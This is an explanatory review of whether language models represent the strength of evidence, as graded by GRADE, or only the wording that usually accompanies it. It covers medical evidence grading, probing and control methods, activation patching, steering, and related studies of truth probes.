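# Whether language models represent the quality of evidence and sources or only the wording that goes with it

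## What grading evidence means and how a language model could do it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from very large amounts of text. People use them to summarise research, and a useful summary conveys how well supported a finding is as well as what the finding is. For example, "Balance exercises change how often older people fall" and "Dance exercises change how often older people fall" differ by one word, but the first has much stronger support. Sherrington, Fairhall and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence on physical activity and falls prevention for people aged 65+ years*, pooled 39 randomised trials of balance and functional exercises, with 7,989 participants, and found 24% fewer falls. They had only one trial of dance, with 522 participants. Its estimate was 34% more falls, with a margin of error from 2% fewer to 83% more. They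 rated the evidence on balance exercises "high" and the evidence on dance "very low", the top and bottom of a four-step scale.

When a language model writes that a finding rests on several large randomised trials, it may do so because something inside it tracks how well the finding is supported, or only because those words tend to appear in sentences of that kind. The difference matters to anyone who relies on a model's summary of the evidence. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, points out that readers can't tell a tentative finding from a settled one if the model asserts both equally firmly.

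### How reviewers grade evidence

An evidence grade rates how strongly the available evidence supports a claim. Medicine has an explicit grading procedure called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which more than 100 organisations have adopted, including the World Health Organization. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) sets out the procedure for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews, which gather and weigh all the studies on a question.

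GRADE has four levels. "High" means that the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. "Moderate" means that the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different, and "low" means that it may well be substantially different. "Very low" means that it is probably substantially different, according to Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021), a set of training slides. The levels don't measure the size of the effect. In *Systemic hemostatic agents initiated in trauma patients in the pre-hospital setting*, a review of drugs against bleeding, the evidence that tranexamic acid lowers deaths in the month after an injury comes from five trials with 34,882 patients and has a high grade. The drug prevents about 12 deaths per 1,000 patients.

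The starting level depends on the type of study. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should be alike in other respects, and a body of such trials starts at high. Observational studies compare people who happened to get a treatment with people who did not, and these groups may have differed beforehand, so the evidence starts at low. Reviewers who use ROBINS-I, a tool for assessing bias in non-randomised studies, may instead start every study at high. They should then generally lower non-randomised studies by two levels, to low, for the lack of randomisation.

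From the starting level, reviewers can move the rating down for five reasons, usually by one level for a serious problem and two for a very serious one:

- Risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies. The 22 trials of beta-blockers in heart failure mostly hid the coming group assignments from the people enrolling patients, and they lost track of almost nobody, so there is little to mark down. For surgery on a slipped lumbar disc, the analysis had a single trial, which hid the assignments inadequately and relied on a crude rating of the outcome by the unblinded surgeon. Schünemann and colleagues would take off two levels for that.
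- Inconsistency, where results differ widely and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness, where the studies and the claim do not quite match, for example when most participants had diabetes and the claim covers everyone with heart disease.
- Imprecision, where few participants or few events leave a wide margin of error.
- Publication bias, the suspicion that unfavourable studies never appeared. Fourteen studies of flavonoids for haemorrhoids showed large benefits, but they enrolled only 1,432 patients between them and most had heavy involvement from sponsors.

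Three things can raise a rating, mostly for observational studies. The first is a large effect that no obvious bias explains. Bicycle helmets, for example, are associated with about 69% lower odds of a head injury, which is enough for a moderate rating. The second is a dose-response pattern. Users of the painkiller rofecoxib had 33% more cardiovascular events at doses under 25 mg a day and 119% more at higher doses. The third is that the likely biases would have worked against the result. A review covering 38 million patients found higher death rates in private for-profit hospitals than in not-for-profit ones, although the for-profit hospitals probably had healthier patients.

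The contrast between "several large trials" and "one small study" is therefore shorthand. Schünemann and colleagues tell reviewers to explain imprecision by the number of participants and events, not the number of studies. The grade also depends on the exact claim. In *Core GRADE 2*, Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025) discuss a meta-analysis in which corticosteroids for pneumonia prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a margin of error from 6 to 52. Imprecision does not lower the grade for the claim that the drugs prevent some deaths, but it lowers the grade by one level for the claim that they prevent at least 10 per 1,000, because the margin of error extends below 10. A small edit that changes a claim's meaning can therefore rightly change its grade.

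Grading evidence also requires judgement, and reviewers can disagree. In *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (2015), a study from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, pairs of professional reviewers graded 160 bodies of evidence and agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.56, where 1 would be perfect. Disagreements can be much wider. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* describes one review of 15 trials that reported 62% fewer deaths with the drug and called the evidence "moderate-certainty". A Cochrane review of 14 trials, from about a month later, called its evidence "very low-certainty". Any human grades that researchers use to test a model will contain some of this disagreement.

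### What a grade is not

A grade rates how well the evidence supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues, 2024) compared 150 Cochrane reviews with later updates that included more data. Of the 29 results graded high, 27 kept their direction and statistical significance, as did 75.6% of those graded moderate, 64.6% of those graded low and 75.0% of those graded very low. Most results held at every grade, and below the top level the grade hardly predicted which would hold. Surviving an update is only a proxy for truth, but it is about the best one available for claims of this kind.

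A practice can be generally accepted without high-grade evidence behind it. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) identified 396 medical reversals, which are established practices that a randomised trial found to be no better than an older or lesser one. Researchers can use these cases as test claims for models, though not every practice had strong evidence before it was reversed. For example, national guidelines recommended compression stockings after a stroke to prevent blood clots in the legs, despite a lack of trials in stroke patients. A later trial of about 2,500 patients found clots in 10% of those with thigh-length stockings and 10.5% of those without. However, there is high-grade evidence that below-knee stockings prevent symptomless clots in passengers on long flights.

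Confidence is harder to separate from the evidence grade because GRADE calls what it rates "certainty". *Assessing causality in epidemiology* gives the GRADE Working Group's definition, the "extent of our confidence that the estimates of the effect are correct". This is the confidence reviewers have reason to hold after going through the evidence, whereas a speaker can be confident with no evidence at all. For a language model, "confidence" can mean the probability it assigns to an answer or how sure its sentences sound, and neither is an evidence grade. For example, a model could assign 99% probability to the answer that the evidence on dance and falls is very weak.

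Source reliability is how often a source's statements prove correct. It describes a source across many statements, whereas a grade applies to one claim. The review by Sherrington and colleagues is a single source, but it contains both the high-graded claim about balance and the very-low-graded one about dance. If a careless newspaper repeated the finding on balance exercises, the evidence from the 39 trials would be just as strong. Reliability is also distinct from source reputation, which is what a language model has stored in training about the credibility of a named source, such as a journal or a tabloid. It is distinct, too, from a track record, which is a list of a source's past successes and failures that the model reads in the prompt.

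### Evidential phrasing

Evidential phrasing is wording that signals support or doubt, such as citations, descriptions of method, "reportedly", and hedges like "may" and "appears to". In English most of it is optional, but some languages put it into the verb. The Turkish sentences *o gitti* and *o gitmiş* would both normally be translated as "he went", but *gitti* strongly implies that the speaker saw it happen or is sure of it, while *gitmiş* reports something the speaker inferred or heard from others. The ending marks how the speaker got the information, not how good it is, so hearsay takes the same form whether it comes from a careful witness or a habitual liar.

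Medical reviews deliberately tie phrasing to grade. Guyatt and colleagues list a standard sentence for each level: a treatment "improves" an outcome at high, "likely improves" it at moderate and "may improve" it at low, and at very low the reviewers write that they are very uncertain. The choice of wording can also help determine the grade. In one example, a lower dose of corticosteroids for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, was associated with 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, but the margin of error ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. Guyatt and colleagues advise reviewers who are deciding between lowering the grade by one level and by two to consider whether "likely" or "may" would give readers the right message. They choose "may" and therefore lower the grade by two levels.

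In text of this kind, a model can easily infer a grade from the wording and doesn't need to do anything harder. The two ivermectin reviews are an awkward case because they cover broadly similar sets of trials, but one uses the vocabulary of moderate certainty and the other that of very low certainty.

### What a model has to work with

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It then incurs a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the penalty. Fine-tuning is further training of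 the finished model on a smaller, more selective set of examples, or on ratings of its answers. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and researchers use it to teach a model new facts or habits under controlled conditions.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token, called the token's hidden state. The hidden state draws on the tokens that came before, so at the last word of a claim it can carry information about the whole claim. Tayebi Arasteh takes the hidden state at that last word from each layer in turn and trains a probe, a simple classifier or regression, to predict the evidence grade from it.

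Information about evidence can enter the hidden states from the weights or from the prompt. The weights hold some of it because the training data included the falls trials or discussions of them. The prompt supplies some when, for example, a user pastes in two abstracts and asks which finding is more solid. Processing a prompt changes the hidden states but not the weights, so a model that handles a pasted abstract well may still have stored nothing about the trial during training.

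### Three possible answers

Suppose a model has learned only which words accompany strong support and which accompany weak support. Given the two bare claims about falls, it should treat them nearly alike. It might still separate them if "balance" often appeared near phrases like "high-certainty evidence" in the training text and "dance" near "uncertain", so success on the bare pair would be little evidence that a model represents more than wording. A better test changes the phrasing without adding information, such as by replacing "suggests" with "convincingly demonstrates" while keeping the description of the trial the same. A model that has learned only wording should then rate the claim about dance higher. Adding that several large trials support the claim would be a less useful test, because a careful human reader with no other information would raise the rating too.

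A model might instead rely on stored source reputations. It should then favour the claim about balance if the prompt credited that claim to Cochrane and the claim about dance to a tabloid, and reverse its preference if the names were swapped. It would have no basis for telling the claims apart if the prompt credited both to the review they come from. It would also have no stored reputation for an invented journal.

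The remaining possibility is that the model grades support independently of wording. Such a model should rate balance above dance however the claims are paraphrased and whichever name is attached, provided it has stored information about the trials or can read about them in the prompt. Its rating should also change when the evidence changes but the tone does not. For example, the rating should drop if the model is told, in a neutral sentence with no hedges, that the people who counted the falls knew who had been dancing. The same should happen with a made-up exercise that appears in no training text, since the model could then rely only on the studies described in the prompt.

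A single model could combine all of these, relying on reputations for news, on vocabulary for medicine, and on a real grade of the evidence for the few questions its training text covered in depth. It could also hold such a grade in its hidden states without using it in its answers.

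## How experiments separate a grade from its wording

Researchers test whether a model's hidden states contain an evidence grade by running graded claims through the model, training a probe on the hidden states, and then checking whether something simpler than a grade could explain the probe's success. The last step is the hardest because wording and support are usually correlated in medical text.

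### From a hidden state to a score

For each claim, the researcher saves the hidden state **h** at one layer, usually that of the last token, which can draw on the whole claim. The probe sees only **h**, never the text. A logistic probe multiplies each number in **h** by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

*p*(strong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w** · **h** + *b*)))

Here **w** is the list of weights, **w** · **h** is the weighted sum and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts **w** and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels as well as they can. A difference-in-means probe needs no such fitting, only two averages:

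**w** = mean **h** of the strong claims − mean **h** of the weak claims

The score of a new claim is then **w** · **h**. Both probes are linear, so **w** picks out one direction in the space of hidden states, and a claim scores higher the further its hidden state lies in that direction. With four grades, Tayebi Arasteh uses the logistic probe to give each grade a probability, then averages the grades, weighted by these probabilities. For example, if the grades are numbered 1 to 4 and have probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the claim scores 3.0.

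Researchers usually measure success with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If every strong claim is paired with every weak claim, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the strong claim has the higher score, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on which score the researcher chooses as the cut-off between "strong" and "weak".

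### A perfect score from wording alone

Suppose that every strongly supported claim in a data set comes from a guideline panel and contains "clinicians should offer", while every weakly supported one comes from a trial abstract and contains "was associated with". For simplicity, suppose also that the model's hidden state has only two numbers. The first represents wording and is 3 for panel wording and −3 for abstract wording. The second represents support. It is 1 for strongly supported claims and −1 for weakly supported ones if the model grades support as well as wording, and always 0 if the model has learned only wording.

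For the wording-only model, the difference in means is (6, 0). Panel claims score 18 and abstract claims score −18, so the probe is 100% accurate with a cut-off at 0. For the model that also grades support, the difference is (6, 2) and the scores are 20 and −20. The probe is again 100% accurate, and this data set can't be used to tell the two models apart.

The remedy is to cross wording with support. The researcher writes equal numbers of all four kinds of claim, including weak claims in panel wording and strong claims in abstract wording, and applies the same probes without retraining them:

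| Claim | Score, wording-only model | Score, model that also grades support |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support, panel wording | 18 | 20 |
| Weak support, panel wording | 18 | 16 |
| Strong support, abstract wording | −18 | −16 |
| Weak support, abstract wording | −18 | −20 |

Both probes classify every claim in panel wording as strong, so their accuracy falls to 50%. However, the AUROC is 0.5 for the wording-only model and 0.75 for the model that grades support, whose probe still ranks strong claims above weak ones when the wording is the same. For the model that grades support, retraining on the crossed set cancels wording out of the averages, so the direction becomes (0, 2) and accuracy returns to 100%. For the wording-only model, both averages become (0, 0), leaving no direction. The fall to 50% therefore shows that the original probe relied on wording, but not that the model represents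 only wording.

Even a retrained linear probe can miss information that is present. For example, a model might mark strong support by giving two numbers the same sign, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and weak support by giving them opposite signs, as in (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), and no straight line separates them.

Real collections of claims rarely fill all the cells of such a design. Tayebi Arasteh built a similar grid to separate grade from truth, with 2,000 true and 2,000 false claims at the low grade and 117 of each at the high grade. But the high-grade true claims all came from one source and the high-grade false claims from another. A probe could tell them apart by source instead of by truth, so only the low-grade comparison was usable.

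### What each control would reveal

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels before training. If a probe trained on shuffled grades still scores well above 0.5 on new claims, the procedure has a flaw, such as copies of the same claim in the training and test sets. The probe in the toy example would pass this control, because wording does predict the grade in that data set.

Control tasks test whether a probe could have succeeded by memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced them for part-of-speech tagging, where a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. In the control task, each word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe on ELMo, an early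 language model, scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer, which can also find non-linear patterns, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The more powerful probe was hardly better at the real task but much better at memorising, which is one reason researchers prefer linear probes even though they can miss non-linear patterns.

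Experiments on evidence grades need to guard against recognition of the source. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, found this problem in models that read images of news pages. A linear probe separated high-credibility from low-credibility outlets perfectly at every layer, even the first, where a model has done hardly any processing. They then gave each outlet a fixed random label, and probes could learn those labels too, with a mean accuracy of 64%. The perfect score therefore came at least partly from recognising the outlet's name.

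*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a control that would suit graded claims well. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning help to solve a task when transplanted. States from early positions help more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than their shuffled controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another. For evidence, the equivalent would be to shuffle grades among claims from the same source. In the toy example, every claim from a panel has the same grade, so the shuffle would change nothing, the control probe would also score 100% and selectivity would be zero.

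*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are trivial and unlike natural language because a word such as "love" must always be a noun or always a verb, so the best model for them purely memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective of the methods compared, although another test had found the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how briefly the labels can be described given the hidden states, which doesn't require tuning the probe for selectivity. Low selectivity leaves open whether the model represents the property because, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers then can't tell whether the probe used the property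 or something incidental.

A lexical baseline tests how well wording alone predicts the grade. Tayebi Arasteh trains a classifier on counts of words and letter sequences, giving more weight to rarer ones, and compares it with a probe on the hidden states and with a classifier that receives both. If the hidden states contain information about the grade that the words don't, the combined classifier should beat the lexical one. *Conditional probing* (2021) generalises this comparison to any baseline. In the toy example, word counts alone would score 100%, so the combined classifier couldn't do better. The comparison would reveal the flaw in the data set but nothing about the model. The baseline is still necessary on a crossed set, because other words in the prompt can differ with the grade. For example, if the prompt describes a trial of 4,000 patients for strong claims and 40 for weak ones,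 the lexical classifier can learn those two numbers.

Tayebi Arasteh also planned a stricter test, using pairs of claims that have nearly the same words but different grades, like the claims about balance and dance exercises. Word counts should be close to useless for telling such claims apart. But the collection contained almost no such pairs, so researchers who want to run this test will probably have to write them.

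Transfer tests train the probe on some topics or grading schemes and test it on others. Their value depends on what changes between the two. The toy probe would still score 100% after moving from heart disease to dentistry if dental panels and abstracts used the same stock phrases as their heart disease counterparts, but it would score 0% on a collection where the strong claims came from abstracts and the weak ones from panels. A failure is also hard to interpret when the labels differ in meaning. For example, one scheme may grade a panel's recommendation and another the risk of bias in a single trial, and a model could represent both along different directions.

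### Changing the hidden state

These tests measure what a probe can extract. To learn whether the model uses that information, researchers change the hidden state and see how this affects the output.

In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, a donor and a recipient, and copy the donor's hidden state at one layer into the recipient's run. Liao and Cao measure how far the answer moves towards the donor's:

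*T* = (patched answer − recipient's answer) / (donor's answer − recipient's answer)

The "answer" is the model's raw score for "Yes" minus its raw score for "No". If the recipient's answer is −2, the donor's is 2 and patching moves the recipient's to 1, then *T* is 3/4. A value of 0 means that patching the layer had no effect, and 1 means that it moved the recipient's answer all the way to the donor's. When only the outlet's name differed between the two pages, *T* stayed near zero through roughly the first 60% of the layers, although the naive probe was perfectly accurate from the first layer on. So for most of the network, the information was available at that position but had almost no effect on the answer.

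Patching copies everything in the hidden state, so the two prompts must differ only in the property of interest. To test for a grade, the donor and recipient prompts should have the same wording but different support. The layer where the effect begins is informative. A large effect in the last layers means little, because the model computes its next word from the last token's final hidden state, so copying that state copies the answer.

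Steering is more specific, because it adds only the probe's direction. Tayebi Arasteh uses

**h**′ = **h** + *α* · *m* · **ŵ**

where **ŵ** is the direction scaled to length 1, *m* is the typical length of a hidden state at that layer and *α* sets the size and sign of the push. If the direction is a grade that the model uses, a positive push should make the model describe the evidence as stronger. A large push in almost any direction can disturb a model, so the study repeats the procedure with random directions and checks that the text stays coherent. Even a clear effect could be due to a change of tone if the direction mixes support with confident wording. A null result is weak evidence too, as the model may use a different direction, or read the grade at another layer or token.

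### Truth probes as a precedent

Researchers had already used most of this procedure to study truth. In an early study, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to separate true from false statements on topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements, then tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. The probes' high accuracy suggested a general representation of truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes on Meta's LLaMA 30b and got 81% to 83% accuracy on scientific facts. When they tested negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. They then trained new probes on the original version of every test statement and 550 negated statements about companies, but these reached only 53% to 60%. Success on unseen topics had not shown that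 the probes detected truth, because all the topics shared the same sentence form.

They got a similar result with a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It looks for a direction along which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. On simple sentences, the rebuilt probes satisfied this condition but were only 50% to 57% accurate. At the last layer, they gave ordinary statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so the probes had mostly learned to detect negation.

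Better data sets could fix the problem with negation, and later probes by Marks and Tegmark were more successful. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, report that these probes generalised well across several data sets, and that shifting hidden states along a difference-in-means direction made the model more likely to call false statements true. Levinstein and Herrmann object more broadly that researchers can train a truth probe only on statements whose truth nobody disputes, and that many other properties coincide with truth on such statements, including "true and commonly believed", "true and can be easily verified online" and "accepted by the scientific community". The last of these is close to an evidence grade, so a truth probe could partly detect grade, or a grade probe could partly detect truth.

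They also doubt that a probe's output is the model's own opinion. Suppose someone forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them or act on them. A probe could extract accurate grades from a hidden state in the same way. They still regard whether models have beliefs as an open empirical question.

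Truth probes also respond to context. Schouten and colleagues gave models a school science question, one or more premises and a proposed answer, and measured how the premises changed the probability that a probe assigned to the answer. For a logistic probe on Llama2-7b, trained without premises, the average probability was 0.50 with no premise, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones. But premises made of random characters shifted the probability about as much as the real ones. Training on examples with premises roughly halved that error. An experiment that adds a description of a trial to a claim should therefore also test the claim with irrelevant text added, or it may mistake the effect of adding any text for an effect of evidence.

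In a further test on Llama2-13b, Schouten and colleagues used a probe direction to push the hidden states of stated premises towards "false". The probabilities of answers that followed from those premises fell by at most about ten percentage points. This suggests that the model uses the direction when it draws inferences, although they measured the effect with the same direction and not in the model's text.

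### When a hidden state counts as a representation

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* gives three criteria for saying that a model's hidden states represent a property. The hidden states must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for a hidden state to misrepresent the property. A probe that succeeds on held-out data is enough to meet the information criterion. To test use, the researcher alters a hidden state so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about the property, changing everything else in it as little as possible, and checks whether the model does its task worse. The test uses every plausible probe because nobody knows which one, if any, resembles the way the later layers read the hidden state.

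Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for beliefs, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree. They carry over to evidence grades fairly well:

- Accuracy: a probe's readings should be right where the model can be expected to know. For grades, they should agree with careful reviewers about well-known bodies of evidence.
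- Coherence: readings should be logically consistent and should survive rephrasing. This is the criterion that a wording-only model fails.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading should work across subjects, so a probe trained on medicine should work on economics.
- Use: the model should rely on the representation when it produces text.

Accuracy fits evidence grades least well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking whether a model's beliefs are reasonable given its evidence, but decided against it because reasonableness is much harder to test than truth. An evidence grade is that kind of judgement. They also leave unsettled claims, such as whether most people benefit from multivitamins, out of the test data, but a test of grading needs such claims to fill the lower grades.

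Researchers disagree about how demanding the criteria should be. On one old view, to represent something is mainly to carry information about it, as smoke does about fire, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that this would make probes directly relevant. *Representation in large language models* (2025) requires more, but objects to Harding's view because it ties representation to a single task. A map of Toronto should help its owner get from any point in the city to any other, and a representation should likewise explain behaviour across many tasks. By this standard, a grade that affects only the answer to "How strong is the evidence?" would be a poor candidate for a representation. The paper also finds Herrmann and Levinstein's "use" too vague about the role a representation must play, and rejects the requirement that error be possible. A map with correct motorways and wrong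 side streets works perfectly for a driver who stays on motorways, so getting things wrong doesn't by itself explain failure.

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* raises the opposite worry, that information alone can't explain what makes an internal state wrong. A language model's task is to predict text, and it may be doing that well even when an observer says it has misrepresented the world. The problem is especially serious for evidence grades. If most writing about a treatment exaggerates the evidence, a hidden state that matches the exaggeration is wrong by GRADE's standard but useful for prediction. Experiments can avoid the philosophical question by specifying the standard they use, but they then measure agreement with the reviewers who assigned the grades.

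### Asking the model

Behavioural experiments need no access to hidden states, so they also work on commercial models. They measure identification and influence with separate questions. Identification is whether the model can tell which evidence is better, for example when asked which of two findings has stronger support. Influence is whether the evidence changes the model's answer to a question about the world, such as "Do dance exercises prevent falls?" To measure it, the researcher asks this question once after a description of many large trials and once after a description of one small trial, with everything else the same. If the probability of "yes" is 80% in one case and 60% in the other, the odds are 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, and the difference in log-odds is about 1.0. The two kinds of question are best asked in separate conversations, since a model that has just graded the evidence may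 give it more weight than it otherwise would.

Liao and Cao used matched prompts in which the article and layout stayed the same while the outlet's name changed. They included invented names to measure the effect of having any name at all. They asked whether the page was a credible news source and, separately, whether the article cited specific sources, records or figures. Both questions are closer to identification than to influence, because neither is about whether the reported events happened. They also wrote well-sourced and suspicious versions of the same facts, matched in length to within 8%. These versions differed only in markers of reliability, so a model could have told them apart by evidential phrasing alone.

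Matched prompts, like probes, need to vary wording and support independently. If a model changes its answer when "one small trial" becomes "several large trials", it may be responding only to the phrase. A failure to identify the better evidence is also ambiguous, because the model may not have followed the instructions. Tayebi Arasteh discarded a model's stated grades if fewer than half of its replies contained a recognisable grade, or if more than 80% of those grades were the same. Without the second rule, a model that always answered "low" would score well on any collection where most claims have a low grade.

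## What next-token training rewards

Developers don't normally train a language model to grade evidence. Next-token training rewards only better guesses at the next token, so a model would learn to grade evidence only if this improved its guesses. The argument that it would has four premises:

1. Texts differ in reliability, and a text that is wrong in one place is more likely to be wrong in others.
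2. A text's reliability therefore affects which tokens come later in it.
3. A model can infer the reliability from the part it has already processed.
4. What the model learns in this way is reliability itself, and not something that tends to accompany it, such as a formal style or the name of an outlet.

Researchers have tested parts of this argument, mostly using truth or the origin of a text instead of the strength of evidence, because truth and origin are easier to label.

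### Why it helps to know what kind of text this is

*Steerable by Design* (2026) gives a simplified case in which all the training text comes from Wikipedia or Reddit and nothing marks which is which. The best prediction is then a weighted average:

*p*(next | text so far) = *p*(Wikipedia | text so far) · *p*(next | text so far, Wikipedia) + *p*(Reddit | text so far) · *p*(next | text so far, Reddit)

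Suppose a slang word has a probability of 0.01 on Wikipedia and 0.20 on Reddit, and the text so far is 90% likely to come from Wikipedia. The best prediction for the word is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029. A few chatty sentences would make Reddit more likely and move the prediction towards 0.20. The same reasoning applies to careful and careless writers, if they continue their texts differently.

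*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that if a model comes close to minimising the next-token penalty, no recurrent neural network below a certain size can distinguish its longer continuations from real ones. So if real articles that start with a mistake go on to contain more mistakes, and a small network could detect this, the model's continuations should show the same pattern. The result covers only the text a model produces, so it doesn't show what the model's hidden states represent.

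It would be surprising if mistakes didn't cluster, but the evidence for this in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) is weak. The paper used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled every event. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label were "certain-false". Two events from the same article were both false 0.090% of the time, roughly twice the 0.044% expected by chance. But these labels record whether an event happened according to the text, so an article that correctly reports that a strike was called off and that no trains stopped running contains two "false" events and no mistakes.

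### A small model that learns to detect falsehood

Ravfogel and colleagues then built an artificial data set in which falsehoods occur together. Each example contains two pairs of a subject and an attribute, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Every subject has one correct attribute. In a proportion *ρ* of the examples both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. Any attribute can appear in a true or a false example, so word counts don't reveal which examples are true.

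Suppose that half the examples are true and that the model has memorised every correct attribute. If it ignores the first pair, it should give the correct second attribute a probability of about one half. If it checks the first pair, it can give the correct attribute a probability of 1 in true examples and spread its guesses evenly in false ones. With many possible attributes, checking lowers the average penalty by

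−*ρ* log *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log(1 − *ρ*)

Knowing whether an example is true can reduce a model's average loss by 0.69 nats when half the examples are true, but by only 0.056 nats when 99% are. When 99% are true, most of the reduction comes from the rare false examples, where a model that always gave the truth a 99% probability would have a loss 4.6 nats higher than necessary. Training therefore rewards a model for noticing falsehood, but only slightly if falsehood is rare.

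The simplest version of the model has one layer and checks the first pair by cancellation. When it processes a subject, it adds the attribute it has memorised and subtracts the subject. When it processes an attribute, it adds the subject that belongs to it and subtracts the attribute. For "France, Paris" this gives (Paris − France) + (France − Paris), which cancels completely, while "France, Rome" gives (Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome), where no terms cancel. The model then rescales the hidden state to a fixed length. After a true pair, the hidden state contains little besides the memorised answer for the second subject, so rescaling enlarges that answer and makes the prediction more confident. The terms left over from a false pair take up much of the fixed length, which makes the prediction less certain. As a side effect, rescaling lets a linear probe separate true examples from false ones,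 which it can't do beforehand.

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained every part of a one-layer model on 512 subjects, with 99% of the examples true. The model learned in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches, it memorised the correct attributes and predicted them confidently even after a false first pair. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, a probe suddenly began to separate true from false, and at about the same time the model became less confident after false pairs. A higher proportion of true examples delayed this second phase, which still occurred at 99.9% but not at 100%. Small models with two to nine layers went through the same phases on English sentences, although each learned only one kind of fact, such as where people work.

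The researchers also tested whether an ordinary language model behaves in a similar way by giving Llama-3-8B sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was 4.55 times less probable when the test sentence followed two false sentences instead of two true ones. A linear classifier separated true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy in all the middle and late layers. When the researchers shifted the hidden states at layer 11 from "false" towards "true", the correct answer tended to become more probable, even after false sentences. This suggests that the model uses this direction. But the preceding sentences were about the same kind of fact as the test sentence, so the model may have inferred only that the list gives wrong languages, which is narrower than judging a writer unreliable.

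The mechanism is also limited to statements that the model can compare with an answer it has already memorised. A model could detect that an article gets the capital of France wrong and treat the rest as less reliable, but it would have no memorised answer to compare with the results of an obscure trial of a new drug. "True" in these experiments just means "frequent in the training data", and a claim can be frequent without being well supported.

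### When errors are consistent

Frequency can't favour the truth when correct and incorrect answers are equally common. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this case by training models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version, the errors were random. In the other, they followed a single false rule for each type of problem, so anyone who knew the rule could predict every wrong answer.

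The obvious measure is how often a model gives the correct solution a higher score than the incorrect one, but this measure is biased. Suppose there are four possible wrong answers to a problem, and together they are as common as the right one. A model that simply reproduces these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.125. The right answer wins every pairwise comparison by four to one, although the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov therefore counts all the wrong answers that the procedure could have generated:

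share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + sum of *P*(each possible wrong answer))

In the example, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125) = 0.5, as it should be for a model without a preference. The choice of measure made a large difference:

| Model size (parameters) | Pairwise wins, random errors | Share, random errors | Share, consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
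| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

The last column includes only problems whose correct and incorrect solutions are equally long, because shorter solutions tend to get higher probabilities. With random errors, the largest model has a modest preference for the correct solution, 9 points above the neutral 50%. The smaller models' shares are low because they assign substantial probability to solutions that never occurred in training, not because they prefer errors. Even on a related set of problems with no errors, the smallest model's share was only 64.1%. With consistent errors, no model showed a preference for the correct solution.

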